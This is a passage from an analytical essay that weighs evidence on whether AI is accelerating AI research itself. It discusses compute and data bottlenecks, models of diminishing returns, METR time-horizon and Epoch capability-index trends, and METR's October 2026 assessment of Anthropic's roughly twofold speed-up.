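Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A further to 1,000 adds nothing. If the lab then doubles T to 20, capability rises to 400 because the lab can use more of the algorithmic improvement. An automated lab with fixed chips could therefore accumulate good ideas that barely improve its models. It might also discard some of them, since an algorithm that excels at large scale may look mediocre in a small test.

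The supply of compute could start to grow more slowly, because power, capital and political opposition all limit it. Cunningham and colleagues report that local resistance led to at least 20 American data centre projects being cancelled in the first three months of 2026.

They reply to Gundlach and colleagues that labs may have found algorithms suited to large training runs because they were enlarging their runs. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have reason to look for algorithms that make better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent. Gundlach and colleagues' own experiments went up to only 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), which is tiny by current standards, and their history stops in 2023. They have strong evidence that past progress depended on scale, but it is still unclear whether future progress must depend on it too.

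### Data

"Algorithmic progress" usually means any improvement that extra compute doesn't explain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that this includes better data, which makes the name somewhat misleading. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that data accounts for most of this progress. Millidge's main example compares the Chinese model Qwen3 (2025) with Meta's Llama 2 (2023). Their designs are nearly identical, but Qwen3 is far better. Millidge attributes the difference almost entirely to more training data and to data chosen to teach the skills that benchmarks measure.

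Labs pay experts to write questions, model answers and reasoning, and they build practice versions of websites and software for AI agents to train in. If most progress comes from this work, a thousand AI researchers looking for better algorithms may not speed progress up much. Millidge compares this work to the expert systems of earlier decades, for which specialists wrote down their knowledge as rules, and doubts that covering human skills one by one would suddenly lead to superintelligence.

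Millidge argues from experience, without detailed evidence, and proposes training old and new model designs on old and new data, with the same compute, to see which change matters more. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) made a comparison of this kind for 2019 to 2025 and found that data improvements contributed more than model improvements. However, they call it naive to conclude that the work on models was much less important.

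Patel and Han may both be right along with Gundlach and colleagues, who credit most of the gain to a new design, because the two studies tested different changes. Patel and Han's comparison starts with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer, so it excludes any gain from the switch from the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on datasets.

How much this would slow the loop depends on whether AI can make the data. Cunningham and colleagues think that better filtering of web text is probably a one-time gain, while AI systems could help produce the examples and practice environments used later in training. That seems most feasible where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and it is harder where only an experienced person can judge the work.

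### Uneven help produces a spurt

AI will probably improve some parts of model training much faster than others. Suppose training requires two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only one of them, halving the compute it needs in each round.

| Process AI improves | Other process | Total compute | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 25 | 50 | 75 | 33% |
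| 12.5 | 50 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 6.25 | 50 | 56.25 | 11% |
| 3.1 | 50 | 53.1 | 6% |

AI is as successful at improving one process in the last round as in the first, but the overall gain shrinks because that process makes up less and less of the total. Overall efficiency can at most double. Smaller efficiency gains also mean smaller capability gains, so each round does less to help AI with the next. A loop that can sustain itself at first will weaken until it no longer can, unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

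Cunningham and colleagues, whose model this example follows, also point to processes that are close to a natural limit. If the low-level code that runs calculations on a chip already achieves 50% of the chip's potential, no improvement to the code can more than double its speed. They call the result in both cases a growth spurt, in which the lab keeps the efficiency it gained but its rate of progress falls back.

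Some researchers expect AI to help most where checking a result takes little compute, for example in making trained models run faster. Testing a new model design takes a lot of compute, because a lab may have to train a large model to see whether the design works.

### Picking the low apples

The easy improvements may also run out. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, picture a robot that picks apples faster and more cheaply than people but can't reach the top of the tree. The apples are possible improvements to an algorithm, and the number left on the tree is

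λ × e^(−r_H x_H − r_A x_A) + (1 − λ) × e^(−r_H x_H)

Here λ is the share of apples within the robot's reach, x_H and x_A are spending on people and AI agents, and r_H and r_A are the rates at which people and agents find apples. Only the first term, which covers the low apples, shrinks when a lab spends more on agents.

Suppose a tree has 100 apples, 40 of them low enough for AI agents to reach. Working alone, the agents would eventually pick those 40 and leave the other 60. If people first pick half the apples at every height, 20 low and 30 high ones remain. The agents then clear the 20 low ones, and people pick the remaining 30 at the same percentage rate as before. So the agents cause a lasting jump in the level of progress but only a temporary rise in its speed. Most other models of AI research treat AI as either making people faster or replacing them entirely.

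Cunningham and Shetty loosely read the evidence from March 2026 as showing that an agent could improve a well-studied algorithm as much as a professional would in a week to a month. But running the agent twice would not double the improvement. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible, human contestants cut the record from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One human invention, a training method called Muon, saved 21% of the time and spread to much larger models. Two contributions from AI systems saved about 1% each, using standard programming tricks. Cunningham and colleagues describe a later METR experiment on the same problem, in which an agent found its first speed-ups cheaply but plateaued after spending a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each 1% of speed-up.

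The agents in these examples are no longer the best available, and stronger models can find harder improvements. A self-sustaining loop could therefore still start if each doubling of an agent's time horizon let it find enough improvements to more than double the next generation's horizon. Whether this happens depends on how many improvements are just beyond current agents' abilities, which nobody has measured. Any jumps in progress may also blend into a fairly smooth curve, because releases are so frequent and human discoveries expose so many new easy improvements.

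### Lambert's "lossy self-improvement"

In a March 2026 Interconnects essay, Nathan Lambert predicts "more linear than exponential" progress. He argues that an intelligence explosion requires that models can keep improving models, that each generation brings a larger improvement than the last, and that the process doesn't lose efficiency as it goes on. He expects friction to undermine all three.

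Some of the friction arises because the work AI can automate is narrow. Agents are good at improving a single number, such as a model's error on a test set. But a model that scores better is not necessarily more useful, and the best researchers make many ideas work together while balancing many measures. Lambert says over 90% of the difficulty in the later stages of training lies in the last 1–3% of performance, which has to be gained without damaging the model's other abilities. He also recalls that AutoML, software that searched automatically for better model designs, caused excitement during his PhD but never changed his job.

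More agents also bring diminishing returns. Copies of similar models tend to propose similar solutions, and someone has to direct them. A researcher may get a lot out of three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 or 400 useful tasks a day. Lambert cites Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design that limits how much parallel work can speed up a job. If 90% of a job can be divided among workers and 10% can't, ten workers finish it about five times as fast as one, and a hundred finish it about nine times as fast. Adding more workers can never make it more than ten times as fast. He expects that the intuition of a few top researchers and time on the chips can't be divided.

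Budgets and office politics could also slow the loop. Labs will let AI run cheap experiments freely, but people will decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of compute. Lambert considers this a minor but permanent drag on progress. He also cites an older argument from Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen that the more science learns about intelligence, the harder further progress becomes.

He expects AI to automate engineering first and then routine model research, such as choosing settings and running minor experiments. He sees no similarly clear path to the next stage, in which models would coordinate thousands of agents or discover a new paradigm. He thinks people are mistaking the steep early part of an S-shaped curve for an exponential.

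Friction doesn't necessarily stop the feedback loop from compounding. In Burtsev's example, the lab used only half of each gain, and the next improvement still became easier. Lambert's case is strongest for losses that grow with scale, such as those that arise when one person directs more and more agents. But he doesn't measure any of these losses, and stronger models might reduce several of them by directing one another.

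### Can agents do open-ended research?

Lambert's claim about judgement can at least be tested. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, August 2026) reports one such test. It used the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet made public. One asked whether a language model's personality can be broken down into traits and controlled by changing the model's internal weights. The other asked for a detector that warns when changes in incoming data are making a model less accurate. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for running the model, additional money for chips, and web access. One author from each original paper then reviewed the agent's result as if for the conference.

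Both reviewers rejected the agents' papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents handled nearly all the engineering without help, including hundreds of experiments on rented chips, and their first ideas resembled the authors' own. But they responded poorly when those ideas had problems. One agent planned about 42 hours of exploration and settled on a method after five hours. The other tried a few possible warning signals that failed and concluded that no such signal could work. AI reviewers raised many of the criticisms the human experts later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both stopped with more than half of their model budget unspent.

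GPT-5.6 Sol, running on different software, failed in much the same way on the second question, although it used up its $3,000 in just over two days. Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some members of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research, and more capable models have appeared since. The results are good evidence of a gap between engineering and research judgement in mid-2026, but weak evidence that the gap will last. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, labs could use their verdicts to train models to do better research. This experiment can't show whether they can, because both papers were bad.

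Favaro and Clark had already replied to the general objection in June, in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. They argue that ideas like the Transformer arrive years apart and that most progress in between is incremental, as researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at that kind of work. Even if it never develops good research taste, they write, each person can direct much more work than before. They also think taste may be one more ability that models lack for a while and then acquire.

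There is some evidence that models' research judgement is improving. Anthropic collected 129 moments at which a researcher working with Claude had made a poor choice about what to do next, and asked various models what they would have done instead. Another model, which could see how each session ended, rated Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion better than the human's choice in 51% of cases. For Mythos Preview, released five months later, the figure was 64%. Because the human had chosen badly in every case, these figures show progress from one model to the next but not that models have matched human judgement.

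The history of algorithms partly supports both sides. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single design change, from the LSTM to the Transformer, supplied 72% of the gain they could reconstruct, so rare ideas matter a great deal. But the Transformer's estimated advantage also grew, from about 77-fold at 2017 levels of compute to about 350-fold at 2023 levels, as labs scaled it up through the kind of incremental work that Favaro and Clark describe.

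Their claim that AI implies "compounding acceleration" even without taste is harder to defend. If setting the direction is 5% of the work and AI makes everything else instantaneous, Amdahl's law limits the speedup to a factor of 20. That would be an enormous but one-time gain. For research to keep accelerating through automation alone, the share of the work left to people would have to keep shrinking.

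### Narrow and broad acceleration

The loop could also compound without much effect on the rest of the world. It needs only the abilities that help with AI research, which Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities. The wider economy depends on broad capabilities, including the ability to do work whose quality is hard to check. Better algorithms might improve narrow capabilities much more than broad ones.

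AI research could accelerate while progress in everything else slows down, if gains in algorithmic efficiency add less and less to broad capabilities. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows by 10% in one period, 12% in the next and 14% in the one after that. If each 1% gain adds 0.5% to broad capabilities in the first period, 0.4% in the second and 0.3% in the third, broad capabilities grow by 5%, 4.8% and 4.2%. A shortage of data could cause this, since an AI system can practise programming against automatic tests, but no such test exists for the judgement of an experienced manager.

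Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They expect it in software, games and mathematics, where computers can check results easily. It could also spread to the messier work that had lagged behind, because an AI system searching for higher benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples, or one that lets a model keep learning while in use.

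The gap between the two kinds of capability also affects how much labs can earn to fund the loop, because customers pay for what AI can do for them, not for how well it improves algorithms. Programming is easy to check and useful for AI research, and companies already pay for it. A lab whose models improved only at programming could therefore still earn money for more chips, but only as much as its customers would spend on software.

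## Do public measurements show steady or accelerating progress?

Public measurements show that AI progress sped up around 2024 and then continued at a roughly steady pace until the summer of 2026. The best models of that autumn scored above this trend. This may be a second speed-up, but only a few models have scored this high so far, and the measurements are noisy.

### The time horizon

METR estimates a 50% time horizon for each model. To find the trend, it usually keeps only the models that set a record when they came out, plots the logarithm of their horizons against their release dates, and fits a straight line. The slope is the number of doublings per year.

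The readings up to February 2026 in this table come from Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, and Sam Donahue (2026), in *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?*

| Released | Model | 50% time horizon | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes | |
| December 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes | |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 3 hours | |
| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | |
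| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | about a work week | |

(METR first put GPT-5 at 2 hours 17 minutes. The figure rose when METR enlarged its set of tasks.)

The horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and every three months from GPT-5 to Opus 4.6. METR's 2025 paper reported an average doubling time of seven months since 2019 and noted that the pace might have picked up in 2024, but it had data from only six recent models. After METR added longer tasks in early 2026, the doubling time was four months for models from 2024 and 2025, and three months for models from 2025 alone, according to the essay *METR Time Horizons*. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold a year if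 it doubles every seven months, and more than tenfold if it doubles every three and a half months.

By then few tasks in the test were still hard. METR can estimate a model's horizon only if the model fails some tasks. The longest task in the set took people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest, so a handful of results determined where the fitted curve crossed 50%. The margin of error for Opus 4.6 spans a factor of 13, or 3.7 doublings, which is about 15 months of progress at the recent pace. Lee quotes David Rein of METR warning that the measurement is "extremely noisy".

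METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports a result of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval that starts at 8.5 hours. That lower bound is below the central estimate for Opus 4.6, so the test gave only weak evidence about how much better Mythos Preview was than Opus 4.6. METR (2026) notes that errors tend to shift all models' results in the same direction, which makes comparisons between models somewhat more reliable than the separate intervals suggest. Even so, METR sees little sense in asking whether a model is 10% or 20% ahead of the previous best.

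METR published a new version with much longer tasks on 20 November 2026, in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Hamza Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. This is close to what the older readings implied, since a horizon of 12 hours in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 46 hours by September. On this measure, progress sped up around 2024 and has been roughly exponential since.

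### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI's index has a similar history. Epoch AI first estimated that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterwards. Its later analysis separates reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, from older ones. The best score rose by 6 points a year among the older models, and has risen by 14 a year among reasoning models since the first of them came out in September 2024. Using the earlier estimate that about 5 points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon, 14 points a year corresponds to a doubling every 4.3 months. The agreement with METR is reassuring, though both measures rely heavily on tasks with checkable answers.

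Epoch AI fitted the 14-point line to the 13 reasoning models that had set records by June 2026, so the autumn models are a fair test of it. The last two rows show their scores, from Epoch AI's newsletter of 11 November 2026.

| Released | Record-setting model | ECI | Trend line |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | o1-mini | 136.6 | 137.3 |
| December 2024 | o1 | 142.7 | 141.0 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | 150.0 | 150.1 |
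| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | 155.1 | 155.0 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | 161.7 | 160.1 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 162.5 | 162.0 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 169 | about 166 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | about 168 |

Fable 5.2 arrived about five months ahead of Epoch AI's line, but Epoch AI also calculated a range that should contain the next record nine times out of ten. For early November that range is about 164 to 174, which puts Fable 5.2 right at the upper edge. GPT-6 Astra, at 169, is well inside its range of about 162 to 171. The two results are not fully independent evidence, because if the line is slightly too low, every later model will tend to land above it.

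Progress appeared to slow over the summer. None of the models Epoch AI scored by 1 September beat Fable 5's June record, and by mid-August the best score was two points below the line. Anyone judging by the latest scores would have seen a slowdown in August and a speed-up in November.

### The jump in spring 2026

People had already asked in the spring whether an acceleration was starting. Mythos Preview came out two months after Opus 4.6, and on Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses a different set of benchmarks, it looked like six months of progress. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered four explanations:

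- It could be a fluke, or Anthropic catching up after a period behind its rivals.
- Anthropic might have increased training compute by an unusually large amount. Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a model about five times as large. A jump of this kind brings later progress forward, but a lab can't repeat it every two months.
- AI might have learned general skills, such as planning and correcting its own mistakes, that work on tasks of any length. Horizons could then grow faster than exponentially even if AI did nothing to speed up research.
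- AI might be making Anthropic's researchers so productive that the feedback loop had begun.

Todd found the first two most plausible. The fourth seemed too weak to Todd, because by Todd's estimate AI was speeding up overall progress only about 1.2-fold. A reader objected to the third, arguing that a junior developer who can finish multi-week tasks isn't necessarily ready to run a multi-year project.

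Todd's caution held up well over the summer. Outsiders put Mythos Preview at about 161 on Epoch AI's index, near the line's value of 159.5 for that week. The next two models to set a record, GPT-5.5 Pro and Fable 5, were less than two points above the line. Todd most wanted a check on METR's test, but it settled little because METR's range for the 50% horizon was 8.5 to 55 hours. That range includes the roughly 40 hours Todd expected, but also much lower values. At 80% reliability, Todd expected a horizon of about 6 hours, while *My picture of the present in AI* guessed just under two hours for the best internal models.

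The autumn scores are harder to explain as Anthropic catching up. Epoch AI's data show that its best model was nearly six points below the line in August 2025, about four below in November and two below in February 2026, before Fable 5 reached the line in June. Fable 5.2 then went six points past it, which catching up alone does not explain. Kelly Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra shares the top of the index with Fable 5.2, so the high scores are not limited to one company. An unusually large training run, or a better training method that both labs adopted, could also explain them.

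A combined trend can also steepen without any company speeding up, if faster-growing companies come to account for more of it. Todd found that the revenue of frontier AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Over that period, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so Anthropic's share of the total was rising. If one firm earns 90 and triples its revenue every year while another earns 10 and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.7-fold in the first year, 4.9-fold in the second and 6.9-fold in the third. A chart of the best AI score at each date can steepen in the same way when a fast-improving lab overtakes a slower one.

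### A new training method

In 2024, labs began putting much more effort into reinforcement learning, which is a well-supported explanation for that year's speed-up and involves no feedback loop. Labs use reinforcement learning to make a language model better at solving problems after pretraining, the stage in which it learns to predict text.

Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, provides evidence that this stage supplied much of the gain. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, was replying to a proposal from OpenAI that labs use pretraining loss to decide when to slow down. The loss measures how badly a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning, so lower is better. The Chinese news site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, gives these figures from the post, with capability on Anthropic's version of the index:

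| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

From GPT-4o to o3, the loss hardly changed while the score rose by 22 points. GPT-4.5 was clearly better at predicting text but scored 12 points lower than o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly equal losses and scored 130, 133 and 140.

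Kaplan concludes that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 computing operations to train, and public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high. Ho and colleagues used public estimates of compute and attributed a little over half of the yearly gain to algorithms. If the real training runs were smaller, or grew more slowly, than those estimates implied, the share due to algorithms should be larger. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that it is 60% or 80%. But the very largest models may not be among those trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, so Kaplan's figures don't rule out a big training run as the cause of the Mythos jump.

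These algorithms need not have come from AI, since people developed reinforcement learning for language models. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, and labs need it for experiments even if final training runs stay fairly small.

A new method can also speed up progress for only a few years. Suppose a lab spends 100 units of compute on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning. Increasing reinforcement learning tenfold raises the total only from 101 to 110, but the next two tenfold increases raise it to 200 and then 1,100. *METR Time Horizons* predicted for this reason that doubling times would return to about seven months during 2026 or 2027. Even if they did, two years of doubling at twice the old rate would leave time horizons about ten times as long as the old rate would have. METR's 3.6-month doubling time from November 2026 shows no sign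 of the slowdown yet. Either reinforcement learning still had room to grow, or something else was sustaining the pace.

### Tests that resemble the training

Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check the answer. Most benchmark questions are of this kind, so scores may rise faster than general usefulness. In its April 2026 study of four measures, Epoch AI found that the three that sped up concentrated on programming and mathematics. The fourth, based on the WeirdML benchmark, rose at a steady rate throughout. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code, with no outside tools, and labs have not trained models for such conditions. However, Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change in that rate.

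METR's November update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tested six models, including the top two on the index, on real work from Epoch AI, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

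These results show that models are weaker at such work, but not how fast they are improving at it, and the evidence on that is mixed. METR found similar exponential trends in several other fields, though from very different starting points. For instance, horizons on tasks that require using a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software. But Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares extrapolations of METR's trend with OpenAI's records of its own staff's work. In those records, the length of task that AI could handle at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the extrapolations predicted. This is the most direct evidence that the public trend overstates progress on real work, but it covers four months at one company, and staff may have given stronger models messier jobs.

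### What a few dozen models can show

Epoch AI's April study also compared eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a fixed date. Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early data, checked how well it predicted the following six months, then added one more AI model to the data and repeated the process. Two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, did best overall on the three measures where progress sped up. A single straight line did clearly worse. But several curves that bend steadily upward did almost as well as the pair of lines, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate.

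The data are therefore good enough to show that the pace changed, but not to show whether it has kept changing. The margin of error for a single model is about 3 points either way, enough to hide the slow acceleration that a weak feedback loop would produce. For example, if the best model gained 14 points in the first year and 15.4 in the second, it would end only 1.4 points above a straight line.

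A levelling-off would be just as hard to predict. METR warns that when only the early part of an S-shaped curve is visible, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where it will flatten.

The data also contain less information than the number of models suggests. OpenAI set ten of the 13 records behind Epoch AI's current line, so the line largely reflects one company's releases. Several of those ten are variants of one another, such as GPT-5 and GPT-5 Pro. Epoch AI also recalculates every score as results come in. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, scored 153.99 in an earlier dataset and 153.06 in September 2026.

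A large acceleration should show up much sooner than a small one. The best score rose by 11.5 points in the five months from Fable 5 in June to Fable 5.2 in November, about twice the usual pace. A single jump of six points on top of the usual pace would fit these scores as well as a doubled pace would. The best score in May 2027 should be around 181 if there was a single jump, or around 188 if the pace has doubled.

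Labs may already have unreleased models that would show whether progress is steady or accelerating. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz grants that the public models alone could fit a one-time jump at Mythos with no other change in pace. But Mowshowitz argues that this explanation fails once Anthropic's unreleased models are included, as METR did when it estimated that the company's progress had become about 1.9 times as fast.

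## How much is AI already speeding up AI research?

In October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had a year earlier, mostly because its researchers were using AI. Both judgements come from METR, which spent 11 weeks examining the company's internal data. They cover only one company, and the public can check only a small part of the evidence.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

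METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Anthropic supplied benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, records of algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys and counts of code. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models themselves.

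METR then wrote a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The public version, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), contains the main conclusions but little of the reasoning behind them. METR concedes that readers have to rely on its judgement much more than would be ideal. In a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the missing details are commercially sensitive and could help other labs go faster.

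The most important measurement left in the public version uses AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before it (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to the passages Mowshowitz quotes. A reanalysis of METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies an earlier trend of about 15.

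Anthropic had put the speed-up at 1.7 in the technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three of these models, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October.

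METR's overall judgement also draws on the redacted evidence. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The judgement applies to well-specified tasks, such as programming problems with a test to pass, and METR is less sure about messier work.

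### How firm is the figure of 1.9?

The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty. As Brinsa explains, it covers errors in each model's score but not METR's choice of which models to include. The result also depends on an assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Other assumptions gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. This is why Lewis's objection that the spacing of index points is partly a matter of choice matters here. Stretching the top of the scale a little makes recent models appear to improve much faster, while compressing it nearly eliminates the speed-up.

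*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. The drop may be because Anthropic was catching up with its rivals, or because its earlier models were less closely tuned to the benchmarks than theirs.

Another objection is that part of the apparent acceleration may be a one-time jump in ability. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes Toby Ord's argument that the Mythos models came from a much larger training run, which would usually produce such a jump. If you allow for it, the remaining trend is only about 1.4 times as steep as before. The unreleased models make it less plausible that a jump alone explains the scores, but dprkay's reanalysis shows that the scores also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before.

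| Method | Speed-up | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| METR's main analysis of AECI | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) | Mowshowitz |
| Anthropic's estimate, without the newest internal models | 1.7 | Infobae |
| Other assumptions about task difficulty | 1.1–2.9 | Brinsa |
| Including models from other labs | 1.4 | Lorica |
| A jump at Mythos, Ord's reading | 1.4 | Rodriguez |
| A jump at Mythos, then a steeper trend | 1.63 | dprkay |

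All of these estimates are above 1, so Anthropic's progress on benchmarks very probably sped up, but the size of the speed-up is much less certain. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied to Ord that the benchmark scores were never METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic did not redact. That may well be true, but outsiders cannot check the redacted evidence. Public data offer some support for METR's result. Karthik Tadepalli, whose simulations of AI research appeared earlier, reanalysed the data expecting to cast doubt on the result, but was convinced by it.

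The index may exaggerate progress because it focuses on tasks that a computer can grade, but it may also miss some real gains. Rodriguez reports METR's observation that AI's scores on mathematics benchmarks have not started rising much faster, even as AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

### More compute, more staff or more AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It had Anthropic's compute figures for many parts of training, which are not public. A rough calculation supports its conclusion. Training compute was already growing before October 2025, so compute could explain the speed-up only if it began growing faster. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the ECI rises by about 6.5 points for every 2.7-fold increase in training compute. If AECI points are about the same size, the extra 14 points a year would require compute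 to grow nearly 40-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. That would be hard to reconcile with Kaplan's figures for the Claude models of 2026.

It is easier to imagine a single training run five times as large as the trend predicts. On the same figures, that run would add about 10 points, but only once, so METR's finding about compute growth does not rule out Ord's objection.

METR subjectively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026, but Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning for this estimate. METR thinks other causes played a large role in late 2025. Hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the speed-up, but METR doubts that they explain why it has lasted. Progress also sped up around when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours, which suggests AI contributed. Researchers told METR they used to skip some experiments because each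 idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they try far more ideas. But Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI, and one thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

If progress became 1.9 times as fast and AI supplied 80% of the increase, AI alone would have made it about 1.7 times as fast. If the true speed-up was 1.4 times, the same share would give about 1.3 times.

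In a comment on METR's report, posted to *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation, pointing out that the industry's 2024 speed-up happened at OpenAI. Anthropic's models showed no similar speed-up until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. Each company had one doubling, at a different time, so the leading edge of the industry did not become four times as fast. Perhaps Anthropic was getting the gains from large-scale reinforcement learning a year later than OpenAI did.

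This is a serious objection to the 80%, because OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, and coding agents were too weak in 2024 to have caused it. A faster pace can therefore persist without much help from AI. However, Kaplan's figures are some evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning arrived late at Anthropic, because they show that the company was already gaining from later stages of training in February 2025, months before its trend steepened. Deciding between the two explanations would require the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

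### What AI does by itself

Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting them. According to McCandlish's summary, METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. METR also saw early signs of more autonomous work in several parts of the training process.

In Anthropic's research automation index from September 2026, Claude took part in over 90% of research work but led only 26% of it. The share it led had risen quickly. Rodriguez reports that Claude was doing almost none of the company's research end to end at the start of the year and about a quarter by August, with people still supervising.

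According to Mowshowitz, Benjamin Todd extrapolated Anthropic's data and found that Claude would lead most of the company's research by the middle of 2027 and could come close to doing all of it by the end of that year. The extrapolation assumes that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the first quarter of the work was, but a lab would naturally hand over the easiest work first. But AI models are also improving, and the apple-picking model allows for stronger agents that can reach the higher fruit, meaning the harder work.

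### Anthropic's figures from June 2026

Anthropic had published some of its internal data five months before METR's assessment, in *When AI builds itself*.

| Measure | Earlier | 2026 | Reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude | Low single digits (before February 2025) | Over 80% (May) | Amount of code, not its value |
| Code merged per engineer per day | 1× (2024) | 8× (second quarter) | "Almost certainly" overstates productivity |
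| Staff output with AI compared with none | – | About 4× (March) | True figure probably somewhat lower |
| Speed-up of a small training program | About 3× (May 2025) | About 52× (April) | People set the goal and the measure of success |
| Most open-ended coding tasks completed | 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May) | Another Claude model judges success |
| Next research step better than the human's | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April) | Only moments when the human chose poorly |

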